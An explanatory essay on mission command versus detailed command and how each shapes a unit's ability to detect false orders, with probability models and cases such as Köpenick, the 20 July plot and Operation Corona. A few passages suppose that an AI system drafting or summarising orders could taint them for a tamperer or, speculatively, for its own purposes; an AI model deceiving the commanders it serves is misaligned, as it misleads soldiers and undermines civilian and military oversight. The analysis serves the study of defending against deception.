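# Mission command, detailed command and susceptibility to false orders

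## The two styles of command and what a false order is

Mission command and detailed command are two ways of directing a military force. Under mission command, a commander gives subordinates a task and its purpose and lets them choose the method. Under detailed command, the commander prescribes what they do, when and how, and keeps decisions at the top. Armies have argued over the two since the nineteenth century, nearly always about which works better against an enemy who moves, hides and cuts communications.

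A false order is one that recipients take for the will of their lawful chain of command but that serves another purpose. Its author may be an impostor, a general planning a coup, or an AI system that drafts orders for a commander to sign. Mission command could make troops either more or less susceptible to false orders. A captain under mission command who knows why he is holding a bridge can compare that reason with what he sees there, which helps him notice that something is wrong. But he is also used to acting for hours without speaking to headquarters, which helps the deceiver. A captain under detailed command knows less about the reason for his orders but talks to headquarters far more often.

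### How the manuals define the two styles

*Command and Control* (1996), a U.S. Marine Corps doctrinal manual reissued in 2018 with only its gendered wording changed, contrasts two responses to uncertainty. Its second chapter, *Command and Control Theory*, starts from the premise that commanders never know as much as they would like. In detailed command, the commander uses a large apparatus of staffs, sensors and communications to reduce the unknowns, then directs everyone from the place where the information collects. In mission command, the commander accepts that the unknowns will remain and arranges the force so that it needs less certainty before it acts.

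Under detailed command, information travels up the chain and orders travel down it. The orders are explicit and subordinates make as few decisions as possible. Such a force reacts slowly, because every report has to reach the top before a decision can come back, and it works badly when something interrupts communication. Under mission command, orders are as short as the commander can make them. Subordinates settle the details with their neighbours as well as their superiors, and they rely on what the U.S. Marine Corps calls implicit communication, the ability of people with shared experience to understand each other from a phrase or a gesture. They need less contact with headquarters and are less affected when the radio fails. Mission command works only if junior leaders have had rigorous training and education.

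The two styles also call for different conduct from subordinates. A commander who uses detailed command wants strict obedience, while one who uses mission command wants initiative. The U.S. Marine Corps adds that a subordinate who is free to choose his method has a greater duty to keep the larger situation in mind and act in line with his senior's wishes. The U.S. Army's term for this kind of initiative is "disciplined initiative", which covers acting without a specific instruction and, at the extreme, against one.

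The U.S. Army has changed its wording more often than the Marines. *FM 6-0* (2003) describes both styles and adopts mission command as the Army's own concept. *Mission Command* (2012) kept both as the basic concepts of command. The shorter *ADP 6-0* (2012) formally defines mission command as the commander's exercise of authority through mission orders so that subordinates can use disciplined initiative within his intent, and *FM 6-0 Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) repeats the definition. *Mission Command* (2019) replaced both 2012 publications. It commits the Army to "decentralized execution appropriate to the situation", which leaves a commander free to centralise when he thinks the situation calls for it.

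All these definitions rely on commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. The U.S. Marine Corps divides every mission into a task, the action to take, and an intent, the result the action should bring about. Intent has priority because events can make a task pointless while the reason for it still holds. In the Corps' view, mission command cannot exist without an intent.

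The manual opens with a short story that illustrates this. A helicopter pilot lands beside Captain Takashima and tells him that an enemy armoured column is driving through ground that planners had judged impassable. Takashima believes this unlikely report because he knows the pilot from a course they took together. The battalion's plan is now worthless, but he remembers its aim, which is to find and destroy the main enemy force. He works out how the battalion could turn and meet the column at a crossroads, then calls his battalion commander to propose it.

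### One order written both ways

Suppose that a battalion sends a company to hold a bridge outside a town called Marl. The example is invented. Under mission command the order might read:

> The field hospital in Marl is moving west tomorrow and needs the main road until noon. Enemy armour may try to cross the river and cut the road. Your company will hold the Marl bridge so that the hospital gets away. You have an engineer section and first call on the mortars. Tell me tonight how you mean to do it.

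Under detailed command it might read:

> Leave the quarry at 0400 by the river road and reach the Marl bridge by 0530. 1 Platoon digs in on the west bank, 100 metres north of the bridge. 2 Platoon digs in 100 metres south of it. 3 Platoon waits at the mill. Let no vehicle cross. Open fire only on my order. Report every 30 minutes. Stay until I release you.

Suppose the enemy tanks find a ford two kilometres to the south. The captain with the short order knows that the bridge matters only because of the road, and the road only because of the hospital, so he can move a platoon or most of the company to the ford and tell the battalion afterwards. His duty is to keep the hospital's road open, and he would fail in it if he stayed at the bridge while the tanks drove round him.

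The captain with the detailed order has been given no reason to care about the ford. If he sees the tanks, he reports them in his next half-hourly report, or sooner if he is sensible, and waits for a new order. If the radio is dead, he must either disobey or hold a bridge that no longer protects anything. But the battalion commander knows where every platoon is to within a hundred metres, and can coordinate the company with artillery, aircraft and neighbouring units under a plan the captain knows nothing about.

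Real orders mix the two styles. The U.S. Marine Corps accepts restrictive instructions in a mission-type order wherever units could not otherwise coordinate, so in practice the short version would also give boundaries, timings and some control of fire. A commander who dictates the position of every platoon may still begin with a sentence about the purpose.

### Where mission command comes from

American doctrine traces mission command to the German *Auftragstaktik*, literally "mission-type tactics". In the U.S. Army's account, the idea grew out of the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, August von Gneisenau and, a generation later, Helmuth von Moltke sought a way to command large armies spread over wide battlefields, where an officer on the spot often understood events better than the general staff. After decades of debate and three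 wars between 1864 and 1871, the principle entered the German drill regulations of 1888. A commander gave his subordinate a goal, the resources and a time limit, and left the plan to him. The historian Martin Samuels, writing on directive command in the German General Staff, quotes a similar rule that the commander states his general views but "the method of execution must be left open". In its 1905 regulations, the U.S. Army similarly instructed officers not to "trespass on the province of the subordinate".

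Historians doubt that the Germans practised mission command as consistently as later admirers suppose. German officers disputed the idea for much of the century, and the freedom they allowed depended on long shared training, which foreign armies tended to leave out when they borrowed the idea. In August 1870 subordinate commanders started battles that Moltke had not planned, with heavy casualties. In December 1941 Hitler forbade the armies outside Moscow to withdraw without his permission, and for much of the rest of the war he intervened in details that a colonel would have decided under the 1888 regulations.

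### Why the label is weak evidence

The U.S. Marine Corps treats the two styles as the theoretical extremes of a spectrum and expects no commander to rely on one alone. The mix he uses depends on the task, the enemy and, perhaps most of all, the quality of his people. The Corps prefers mission command for operations in general and allows detailed command for procedural or technical work. A battalion may therefore run its artillery by strict procedure and send out patrols with a sentence of guidance on the same day.

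Armies that profess mission command also drift toward detailed command. The Marine Corps manual gives an example in the same story that features Takashima. Lieutenant Colonel Hewson watches his platoons as green symbols on a screen, zooms in on one and orders it up a small valley that looks like an excellent approach on the map. Lieutenant Connors, who leads the platoon, can see that thorn bushes fill the valley from side to side, and one of her squads has already spotted a better route 200 yards ahead. She expects trouble for slowness if she obeys and for disobedience if she does not, and she thinks sourly of the decentralised control her instructors taught at officers' school.

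*Misunderstanding Synchronization*, a Marine Corps Association article on coordination and initiative, endorses the Army officer Robert Leonhard's statement that the Army "praises directive control but practices detailed control". Directive control is another name for mission command. *The Myth of Mission Command*, published by The Strategy Bridge in 2014, extends the criticism to American and NATO manuals, which it describes as full of redundant detail and top-down control.

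These are arguments by reformers who wanted more decentralisation, and neither man counted orders or measured how units behaved. The U.S. Army's own account is better evidence. When the Army narrowed the term in 2019, it explained that since 2012 it had used "mission command" for a philosophy, a staff function and a technical system at the same time. The phrase had replaced "command and control" and in practice often meant the same thing. An officer who reported in 2015 that his unit was good at mission command might have meant that it trusted its lieutenants or that it had good radios.

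The drift toward detailed command has causes that a change of vocabulary does not remove. Screens like Hewson's make close control easy. The U.S. Marine Corps observes that organisations marked by distrust also tend toward detailed command, although distrust is not part of the style's definition. *Understanding Command Approaches*, written by a postgraduate of the military theorist Michael Elliott-Bateman at the University of Manchester, describes a deeper cause. Elliott-Bateman's group proposed that armies that believe combat has an underlying structure try to impose control from above, while those that believe it is chaotic do not. If that is right, an army can adopt the words of mission command and still command in detail, because its view of combat has not changed.

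When a unit from an army with a mission command doctrine falls for a deception or sees through one, the case is evidence about mission command only if the unit actually worked that way. The orders it normally received, how often it had to report, and what happened to junior officers who departed from instructions for good reason would show this better than the army's manual.

### The kinds of false order

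For any given mission, a commander takes orders from only one superior. The U.S. Marine Corps calls this unity of command, and it links each unit through an unbroken chain to the top, which in a constitutional state means the civilian government. A false order relies on the authority of that chain. In a variation on the Marl bridge example, the hospital does not exist, and the bridge carries the only open road to the capital, where parliament is to vote at noon. Someone who wants the members to miss the vote has several ways to put a company in their path.

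A forged order is a false order whose stated sender did not send it. Forgery does not require technical means. In October 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker with a criminal record, put on a second-hand captain's uniform, stopped some soldiers in a Berlin street and took them to the town hall of Köpenick. He claimed to be acting on the emperor's orders, had the soldiers arrest the mayor, and left with the town's cash.

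He can also work through the battalion commander without the commander's knowledge. This produces a tainted order, a false order that a real commander issues in good faith after someone or something else has shaped its content. For example, a staff officer who wants the road closed invents a report of enemy tanks, and the alarmed commander sends a company to the bridge. The signature is genuine and the commander believes in the order, so he will confirm it if the captain telephones him.

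U.S. Marine Corps doctrine explains why this is easy. A staff has no formal authority, but it handles most of what the commander sees. The doctrine warns that people become less able to judge how reliable information is when they get it second-hand, especially when technology displays it impressively. An AI system that summarises reports or drafts orders is in the same position as a staff officer.

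The remaining possibility is that the battalion commander sends the order himself, with the rank to do so, but lies about the reason. The hospital is then a false purpose, an invented reason meant to make a false order seem legitimate. The best-known case is the attempt to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944. The conspirators used an existing emergency plan, Operation Valkyrie, and told units of the Reserve Army that Hitler was dead and that a clique of party leaders was trying to seize power. Major Otto Remer, who commanded the guard battalion in Berlin, received his instructions from the city commandant, Paul von Hase, who really was his superior and was in the plot. Remer's men sealed off the government quarter, but changed sides after the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, put Remer through to Hitler on the telephone.

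An order is called false because it deceives, whether or not the cause behind it is good. Few people today, for example, would wish that Remer had been more suspicious.

The kinds overlap, since a forger will often add a false purpose as well, but the distinction matters because a check that exposes one may miss another. A call to the commander exposes a forgery, but not a tainted order or a lie by the commander himself. A colonel who openly tells his men to arrest the members of parliament has given an unlawful order rather than a false one, because the men know what he wants and can refuse. An honest mistake by a lawful headquarters is not a false order either, however much harm it does.

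### Why soldiers' knowledge matters

Taking over a state by force requires people to block roads, guard ministries and make arrests, and those people can refuse. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Conscripts heard de Gaulle's radio address on their transistor sets, many refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. In Moscow in August 1991, security force officers balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and that coup also failed.

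The check does not always work. Soldiers have knowingly joined many coups, and some coups have succeeded with a few hundred men while the rest of the army stayed in barracks. Still, a plotter who cannot persuade enough soldiers has to do without them, unless he uses a false order to get their help without revealing his purpose. The company at Marl would turn members of parliament back from the bridge without having agreed to interfere with a vote.

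AI makes this problem urgent now. A disloyal staff officer works in one headquarters, among colleagues who may become suspicious, whereas a single AI system could draft or summarise orders in many headquarters at once. It might serve the purposes of someone who had tampered with it or, more speculatively, its own. Replacing soldiers altogether with machines would also remove the check that comes from soldiers' ability to refuse. But as long as forces consist mostly of people, someone who wants their help for a purpose they would reject needs them to misunderstand what they are doing.

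### Two separate questions

How likely is a unit to notice a false order, and how much does the deceiver gain if it does not? People who praise or blame a style of command for its security often answer one of these and assume the other. Write *p* for the chance that someone notices in time to stop the order, and *G* for what the deceiver gains when nobody does. His average gain from a false order is then

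(1 − *p*) × *G*

A deceiver may prefer to attack the force that is better at catching false orders. In an invented example, units under one style catch six false orders in ten, and each one that gets through is worth 10 to the deceiver. Units under the other style catch four in ten, but each one that gets through is worth only 5. The deceiver's average gain per false order is 0.4 × 10 = 4 against the first style and 0.6 × 5 = 3 against the second.

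Both *p* and *G* can vary within a style of command. The chance of notice, *p*, depends on the kind of false order, the people who receive it and how wrong the situation looks to them. The gain, *G*, depends on how many units act and how far they go beyond the literal instruction, so a subordinate's initiative can help whoever sent the false order.

Nobody appears to have given the same false orders to comparable units trained in each style and counted how many noticed. There is related evidence, such as experiments on obedience and records of real deceptions, and much argument from doctrine. Any estimate of *p* or *G* for either style is therefore an inference from other settings, and its strength depends on how closely those settings resemble that of a captain who receives an order at a bridge.

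## What a stated purpose lets a subordinate notice

A captain can notice that an order is false only if he has something to compare it with. Under mission command he can compare it with the purpose of the operation. Under detailed command he mostly has to go by the order's form, its sender and its fit with earlier instructions. Some false orders conflict with the purpose but pass these other checks, or the reverse. Genuine orders also often look strange, so an order that fails a check is usually genuine.

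### Testing an order against two purposes

The U.S. Army's *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2024), a manual for the Army's most junior commanders, starts the analysis of any mission with the question "What have I been told to do, and why?" Leaders at every level must understand the mission and the intent one and two levels above their own, so a platoon leader should know what his company and battalion are trying to achieve. In *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009), the Canadian defence scientist Keith Stewart quotes a similar British Army rule that officers and non-commissioned officers should train to understand the intent two levels up and to command one level up.

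The U.S. Army's stated reason for its rule is that such knowledge makes disciplined initiative possible. The value of this knowledge against false orders is an inference from what the Army calls nesting, in which each unit's purpose serves the purpose of the unit above it. In a nested plan the main effort, the unit whose success matters most, has the same purpose as its headquarters, and the other units have purposes that help the main effort. The manual's example mission has a platoon defend a line "to prevent the envelopment of A Company, the battalion main effort". A lieutenant who receives this order can check it. He should already know from the battalion's intent whether A Company is the main effort, and he can see on the map whether his line protects it.

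In the version of the Marl bridge example where the field hospital is real, the battalion wants the main road open until noon so that the hospital can leave. The brigade, one level higher, wants to keep the enemy east of the river until reinforcements arrive. The captain receives a message ordering him to close the road to all vehicles from 0800 to noon. If he knows only his task, this looks like an ordinary roadblock, but if he knows the battalion's purpose, he can see that it would keep the hospital from leaving.

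If the order conflicts with the battalion's purpose, he should also check it against the brigade's, because plans change. If enemy tanks had crossed the river in the night, the brigade might give up the hospital's road to keep them from using it, and the order would serve the brigade's purpose but not the battalion's. If neither purpose explains closing the road, he has a much better reason to ask questions.

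The captain can also compare the order with what other units are doing. The manual expects leaders to know the missions of adjacent and supporting units, and under mission command a captain will normally be talking to his neighbours. If the company in Marl still expects to let the hospital through at 0900, one of the two companies has a wrong or outdated order.

A platoon leader can also check an order against his understanding of the enemy. The U.S. Army wants platoon leaders to understand the assumptions their company commander has made about the enemy, and to tell him where their own differ. They must also study the ground themselves instead of passing on the battalion's terrain map. If a disloyal staff officer invents a report of tanks to get a road closed, the lieutenant at the bridge may have worked out the day before that tanks cannot climb the far bank, which would give him reason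 to doubt the report.

A platoon leader's knowledge of the higher levels is likely to be incomplete, though. The U.S. Army's *The Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2007), an earlier edition of the manual, told him to understand the situation two levels up but to follow events in real time only at company level. His idea of what the battalion wants may be several hours old, so a genuine order that reflects a decision made an hour ago can look as wrong to him as a false one.

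### What the recipient of a detailed order can test

A captain who receives detailed orders without reasons can still examine the orders themselves. U.S. Army orders follow standard formats and usually come in sequence, with a warning order before the full operation order. A fragmentary order is a short order that changes an existing one, so anyone who receives one can ask which order it changes. If headquarters never issued that order, something is wrong.

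A subordinate can check the sender by voice, by signature, or by asking for the current authentication code, which an impostor on the radio should not have. He can ask why a messenger he has never met brought the order at three in the morning, when orders from this battalion always come at the evening conference. He can check the procedure, because a fire mission that skips a safety check is suspicious whatever its purpose. He can also compare the order with the plan he already has. If the plan assigns the river road to a supply column from 0400 to 0500, an order that puts his company there at 0400 needs an explanation.

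These tests take little judgement, so a tired corporal can apply most of them, and two corporals will usually reach the same answer. A detailed order also gives a forger a lot to get wrong. The detailed version of the Marl order has two times, a route, three platoon positions and a reporting schedule. If the river road has been under water since Sunday, a headquarters that tracks every platoon would probably know it.

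Mission command gives up some of this protection. Its orders are short, which makes them easier to forge. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Creating Effective Command and Control* also recommends sending critical, time-sensitive information straight to the commander who needs it, even if that skips a level of command, and informing the levels in between afterwards. This makes sense in a fast battle, but it means that a message that skips a level is not much of a warning by itself.

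A force can use both sets of tests, since real orders mix the two styles and units under mission command also have codes and order formats. The styles differ in which tests are most available to a subordinate and which he has practised using.

### Which false orders each comparison exposes

Checking an order's form and sender works best against forged orders. If the soldiers who followed Wilhelm Voigt to Köpenick had known the true purpose of their duties that day, they might have become curious, but checking his identity with their barracks would have shown that he was an impostor.

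Those tests are nearly useless against tainted orders, because a tainted order really does come from headquarters, at the usual hour and in the usual format. The captain has to rely instead on the stated purpose and on his neighbours. His chances of noticing a problem depend on how the order was tainted. If a staff officer secretly adds a task to a plan but leaves the intent alone, the task may not fit the intent. If he deceives the commander about the enemy, the commander will sincerely write an intent based on that false picture, and the task will fit it.

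This gives commanders a reason to write the intent themselves. Field Marshal William Slim, who led the British 14th Army in Burma, let others write most of his operation orders but always drafted the intention paragraph himself. Irion and Callison, in *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare*, present this as good leadership. It also gave his subordinates a passage in Slim's own words against which they could check what his staff had written.

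When a commander himself lies about his purpose, his orders still pass every check of form. Major Remer's orders in July 1944 came from his real superior, and he changed sides only when he learned that Hitler was alive, which contradicted the plotters' story. Soldiers can sometimes discover such a lie by checking the facts behind the stated purpose. If the hospital at Marl does not exist, a corporal on a motorcycle can find that out in ten minutes.

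Whether a subordinate can notice a lie also depends on the level at which it enters, because the rule of two levels up usually helps only those directly beneath the lie. Suppose that the brigade commander is lying. The battalion commander can compare the brigade's false purpose with the division's genuine one. The captain below him knows the purposes of the battalion and the brigade, but these agree because the battalion commander derived his in good faith from the lie. The lieutenants and sergeants further down are even worse off. Anyone below the battalion commander has a genuine purpose to compare with the false one only if it arrives by another route, as President de Gaulle's broadcast reached the conscripts in Algeria.

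### How much an odd-looking order proves

If the captain finds a mismatch, the probability that the order is false depends, by Bayes' rule, on how common false orders are, how often false orders look odd and how often genuine orders look odd.

P(false | odd) = P(odd | false) × P(false) ÷ P(odd)

P(false | odd) is the probability that an order is false given that it looks odd. P(odd) is the probability that an order looks odd, whether it is false or genuine.

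Nobody has measured these quantities for military orders, so the figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose that 1 order in 1,000 is false, and that 2% of genuine orders look odd because the plan has changed, a clerk has made a mistake or the commander knows something the captain does not. Suppose also that the recipients know the real purpose and that half of the false orders look odd against it. Out of 100,000 orders, 99,900 are genuine and 1,998 of those look odd, while 100 are false and 50 of those look odd. About 2.4% of the 2,048 odd-looking orders are therefore false.

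The other rows of the table change one or two assumptions at a time. Every row counts 100,000 orders.

| Case | False orders that look odd | Genuine orders that look odd | Chance that an odd-looking order is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients know the purpose; 50% of false orders look odd | 50 | 1,998 | 2.4% |
| Recipients do not know the purpose; 10% of false orders look odd | 10 | 1,998 | 0.5% |
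| The false purpose is coherent; 2% of false orders look odd | 2 | 1,998 | 0.1% |
| Recipients know the purpose but find 10% of genuine orders odd | 50 | 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Clumsy forgeries meet strict procedure; 80% of false and 1% of genuine orders look odd | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| As in the first row, but 1 order in 100 is false | 500 | 1,980 | 20% |
| As in the second row, but 1 order in 100 is false | 100 | 1,980 | 4.8% |

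Under the starting assumptions, an odd-looking order is about five times as likely to be false if the captain knows the purpose, but it is still almost certainly genuine. If false orders come with a coherent false purpose, they look odd exactly as often as genuine ones, so the chance that an odd-looking order is false stays at the initial 1 in 1,000.

A 2.4% chance that an order is false is a good reason to query it but usually a poor reason to refuse it. A captain who queries every odd-looking order will ask about 41 questions for each false order he finds. If he receives 20 orders a day, he will query one roughly every two and a half days and find a false one about every 100 days. If a query takes five minutes, the habit takes little time. If he refused all those orders, he would wrongly disobey 40 times for each time he was right. Refusal would make sense only if obeying a false order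 did more than 40 times as much harm as refusing a genuine one. An order to shell a town might meet that condition, but an order to close a road for a morning usually will not.

An order that looks normal can still be false. In the first row, half of the false orders raise no suspicion, so about 1 in 2,000 of the orders that look normal are false.

The fourth row shows the main objection to relying on purpose. A captain whose superiors encourage him to think about the reason for every order may find fault with more genuine ones. If he finds 10% of them odd instead of 2%, the orders he suspects are no more likely to be false than those suspected by a captain who knows no purpose at all. He does find five times as many false orders, 50 instead of 10, but he also asks five times as many questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how disruptive a question is, which varies between a quiet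 headquarters and a battalion under fire.

An experiment by Lawrence Shattuck, an officer at West Point, bears on how often genuine orders surprise the people who receive them. Shattuck had U.S. Army battalion commanders write orders and their company commanders plan from them. He then presented two unexpected changes in the situation and compared the company commanders' decisions with what their battalion commanders had expected. According to Stewart, the battalion commanders judged that the decisions matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases, and the researchers later discounted six of those. The company commanders whose decisions did not match had generally not referred to the intent statement.

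If captains and their commanders differ this often about what a purpose requires, many genuine orders will look odd just after a surprise. If genuine orders looked odd at the rate of Shattuck's mismatches (15 in 32, or 47%), only about 0.1% of odd-looking orders would be false, and oddness would be almost worthless as a sign. The real rate is probably much lower. Stewart objects that the battalion commanders seem to have judged whether a captain chose their own preferred solution, when a different one might have been within their intent. A captain can also see the sense in an order he would not have given. But the study suggests that a captain who knows the purpose may still be a poor judge of what serves it.

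The bottom two rows show the effect of the base rate, the share of all orders that are false. A captain should use that week's rate for the kind of order he has received. Orders to collect fuel are almost never false. An order to surround his own country's parliament during a political crisis is more likely to be false, so the same degree of oddness should worry him much more.

Several signs together can also justify more than a query. Suppose the order to close the road conflicts with the battalion's purpose, and the company in Marl has heard nothing about it. If the two signs were independent and each as strong as the one in the first row, the chance of a false order would rise to about 38%. The real figure would usually be a good deal lower, because the signs are seldom independent. A genuine emergency changes the purpose and leaves the neighbours uninformed at once.

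### When the purpose is vague, secret or never arrives

All of this assumes the captain has a usable statement of purpose. In the early 1990s the decision researcher Gary Klein and his colleagues analysed 35 intent statements that U.S. Army brigade and battalion commanders had written during field exercises. Stewart reports that only eight mentioned the goals of the higher headquarters, although Army practice called for subordinates to understand the plan two levels up. More than a third of the content described the plan, which already appeared elsewhere in the order.

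Klein suspected that commanders left out the goals of the division or corps partly because nobody in the exercise was playing those headquarters. Stewart considers a less charitable explanation, that commanders who expect to control the details see no need to explain the context to people who will have little freedom. The standard format for an operation order also has a separate place for the mission of higher headquarters, so some captains may have found it there. Even so, judging by the figures, a subordinate often gets one purpose to test his orders against, surrounded by a description of method that doesn't help him test them.

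Officers in different armies also give purpose different weight. In a survey that Stewart cites, A. D. Firth asked 30 British and 30 American officers which mattered most to them as commanders: their task, its purpose or the higher commander's intent. Over 80% of the British chose the intent and none chose the task. About 40% of the Americans chose the intent and about 30% the task. Sixty officers' opinions are thin evidence of how officers act in the field, but they suggest that two allied armies with similar doctrine may differ in how quickly they notice a task that has lost its purpose.

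Some statements of purpose are too vague to expose a false order. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* warns commanders against useless phrases such as "we will attack vigorously", which no order, false or genuine, could contradict. One of its good examples is to block the enemy north of a named road so that Company C can reach its objective unimpeded. That purpose includes a place, a direction and another company that the subordinate can radio. Commanders who write poor statements are not necessarily careless. Krueger, who observed brigades at a U.S. Army training centre, found in *Commander's Intent and CCIR* that commanders gave their intent considerable thought but often approached it from a preconceived angle.

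Commanders seldom state which outcomes they want to avoid, though this might help subordinates most in spotting a false order. Klein calls these outcomes "anti-goals" and includes them in his list of what an intent can contain. In Stewart's comparison of three studies, anti-goals were the least used item in the American statements and the lowest rated by 76 Australian officers, and the British list had no equivalent. If a commander at Marl had written "whatever happens, the road must not close before noon", the false order to close it would have been obvious to anyone who had read that statement.

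Commanders may also withhold the purpose deliberately, because a captured soldier cannot reveal what he does not know. Sometimes they replace it with a cover story. Many Russian soldiers captured in Ukraine in early 2022 said their officers had told them they were going on an exercise. Their orders were genuine in the sense used here, since they served the aims of the lawful chain of command. But a unit used to cover stories and unexplained missions will see many genuine orders that do not fit their stated purpose or have none. In the table, this raises the number of odd-looking genuine orders, so an order's looking odd is weaker evidence that it is false.

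Lack of time has a similar effect. The U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (2025) reports that the courses that train junior leaders usually allow four to eight hours for planning. In the field, a lieutenant may have one or two hours after headquarters changes his orders, on little sleep and with an incomplete picture of the enemy. He has to choose a route, brief his squads and get them moving. He can easily skip comparing the new task with the battalion's intent, because nothing visible goes wrong if he does.

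The lowest-ranking soldiers know the least about why an order was given. The U.S. Army wants information to reach the lowest possible level, but its rule about understanding intent two levels up applies to leaders. A rifleman hears the order from his squad leader, who heard it from the lieutenant, and a hurried retelling is more likely to keep the task than the reason. Slim worked hard to prevent this, visiting his front-line units and explaining to the men, through an interpreter when necessary, how each one's work contributed to the result. Few commanders can do that for every operation, and nobody can do it in the hour before a company moves. A private at the Marl roadblock may know only that the lieutenant wants the cars turned back, and his first clue to the roadblock's purpose may come from a driver who protests that she is a member of parliament on her way to vote.

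## What a deceiver needs under each style

A deceiver who wants the Marl bridge closed has to produce an order that the captain will accept. A detailed order contains more facts that the deceiver could get wrong than a short one, but it doesn't have to explain why the bridge matters. A short order has to include a reason that the captain believes. A captain who pursues a purpose may help the deceiver much more than one who carries out a prescribed task, or hardly at all if the deceiver has chosen the purpose badly.

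### The cost of detail

Let *k* be the number of facts in an order that the recipient can check, and *q* the deceiver's chance of getting any one of them right. If his errors are independent of each other, his chance of getting every fact right is

*q*ᵏ

Suppose the detailed Marl order contains 20 checkable facts, including the reference numbers and unit names found in real orders, and the short one contains 4. These figures and the values of *q* in the table are invented.

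| Author of the false order | Chance of getting each fact right (*q*) | All 4 facts right | All 20 facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who mostly guesses | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Outsider who has studied the battalion | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Insider with the real data | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.98 |

Adding sixteen facts to an order cuts a well-informed outsider's chance of getting every detail right by more than half, but reduces an insider's by less than two percentage points. A staff officer forging an order can copy the platoon positions from the same map his colleagues use, so he gets them wrong only if he miscopies them. An AI system that drafts orders in the headquarters would have the same data. Detail therefore protects a force far more against outsiders than against insiders.

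Even against outsiders, the protection is weaker than the table suggests, because the formula assumes that the captain notices every mistake. If he notices only half of them, the second outsider's 20-fact order gets through 60% of the time instead of 36%. Captains overlook mistakes partly because genuine orders contain them too. A careful staff that gets each fact right with probability 0.999 still makes a mistake in about 1 in 50 orders of that length, and a tired staff at 0.99 does so in nearly 1 in 5. A captain who receives that many faulty orders will correct a wrong grid reference himself and carry on, and he will do the same with a forged order.

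The facts are not independent either. A deceiver who captures a copy of the plan learns all 20 at once, and they stay correct until the headquarters changes the plan.

The deceiver can also send a short order. A headquarters that commands in detail issues a long order and then adjusts it with short ones. "Stay at the quarry until I call you" has hardly any facts to get wrong, because the genuine plan has already supplied the rest, and a captain who hears such corrections all day has little reason to find one strange. The risk of a mistake becomes high only if the deceiver has to send several. Five short orders of 4 facts each contain as many facts as the long one, so his chance of getting them all right is again 0.36.

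### Operation Corona

The British Royal Air Force (RAF) used short corrections of this kind against German night fighters. Early in the war, the Luftwaffe (the German air force) covered the approaches to Germany with sectors. In each one, a ground controller used radar to guide a fighter until the pilot could see a bomber. The RAF swamped the sectors by sending its bombers through in one dense stream. The Luftwaffe then tracked the stream with a network of radars, and controllers directed fighters towards it by radio. Pilots now had to do more for themselves, but they still relied on a voice from the ground to tell them where the bombers were.

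In Operation Corona, German speakers in England gave German pilots misleading instructions on the frequency their controllers were using. Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret*, a page on the wartime work of the transmitter site in the English Midlands, describes the method. Listeners at RAF Kingsdown in Kent waited for the German controllers to come on the air and noted their frequency. Rugby then had less than two minutes to tune a transmitter to it. The transmission was powerful enough for the German speakers at Kingsdown to pass as the pilots' own controllers.

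Many of these speakers were German Jews who had fled to Britain and had no foreign accent. They first broadcast on the night of 22 October 1943, during a raid on Kassel. According to the Secret WW2 Learning Network's *Operation Corona*, they countermanded the real controllers' orders, sent fighters away from the bomber stream and told others to land immediately.

In the formula's terms, the speakers had few facts to get right in each message and knew them well. A false instruction needed the right frequency, the right accent, the controllers' vocabulary and a plausible destination. Southern Methodist University's page *Operation Corona* explains that the Y Service, which monitored enemy radio for the RAF, already knew the Luftwaffe's practice closely when the impersonations began. Although the British were outsiders, they had listened long enough to have a *q* close to an insider's.

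How much Corona achieved is uncertain. The RAF used it on every raid from 3 November 1943, so its commanders evidently thought it worth the effort, but this left no later raids without Corona for comparison. Rugby Radio Station credits it with success but concedes that nobody will ever know how many aircrew it saved. The accounts that call it a success come from the British side, and the broadcasters enjoyed the work.

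The Luftwaffe's response is better evidence that the false orders were more than a nuisance it could ignore. It replaced its male controllers with women, whose voices the male speakers at Kingsdown could not imitate. Pilots could easily check whether a controller was a woman, so for a short time the impostors had almost no chance of passing. The British then found German-speaking women. A check of this sort works until the deceiver learns the new answer, and the Luftwaffe had to broadcast the answer every night.

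The pilots were vulnerable partly because of the style of command. They were used to receiving abrupt instructions without reasons and acting on them at once, so a false "land immediately" sounded like a real order. They knew the purpose of their flight, and an order to land while bombers were overhead conflicted with it. But fog over the airfields or a shortage of fuel could explain such an order, and a pilot had no time to check.

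The rest of the deception had little to do with command style. Anyone with a strong enough transmitter could reach the pilots, who had no reliable way to tell one German voice from another. Ground radar tracked the bombers, so a pilot whose superiors encouraged initiative would have listened to the same frequency just as attentively. Permission to follow his own judgement might have saved him from a false course if he had seen the bombers or the fires they had started, but it would not have helped much if he saw nothing.

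The British needed only literal obedience. They wanted the fighters to be somewhere else for half an hour, and a pilot who landed as instructed gave them that without using any initiative. Even a pilot who recognised a false instruction now had two voices to choose between, and might lose time doubting the real one. Ryan and Singer's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) distinguishes deception that increases an enemy's uncertainty from deception that makes him confident of the wrong thing. Corona could still make a pilot uncertain after failing to mislead him.

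### Dividing an operation into routine tasks

Soldiers under detailed command often carry out tasks without knowing what the tasks add up to. A deceiver inside the headquarters can use this by dividing an operation into parts that each look ordinary. In the version of the Marl example where somebody wants to keep members of parliament from a vote, one company closes the bridge for an inspection, another holds up traffic for a convoy, and a third guards a level crossing. Each captain has had orders like these before. To see that the three orders together cut off the capital, someone would have to look at them all on one map and know the date of the vote.

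The drawback for the deceiver is that more people receive an order, and any one of them may notice something. If *n* units each notice with probability *s*, independently of each other, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − *s*)ⁿ

Suppose a single company given the whole operation would detect the deception half the time. If the deceiver divides the operation among ten units, he is more likely to succeed only if each unit has less than about a 7% chance of noticing. At 2% he succeeds 82% of the time, but at 10% only 35%. The threshold depends on the invented 50% figure, but any such figure would give one. Dividing the operation helps the deceiver when each part looks innocent enough to make up for the larger number of units that might notice.

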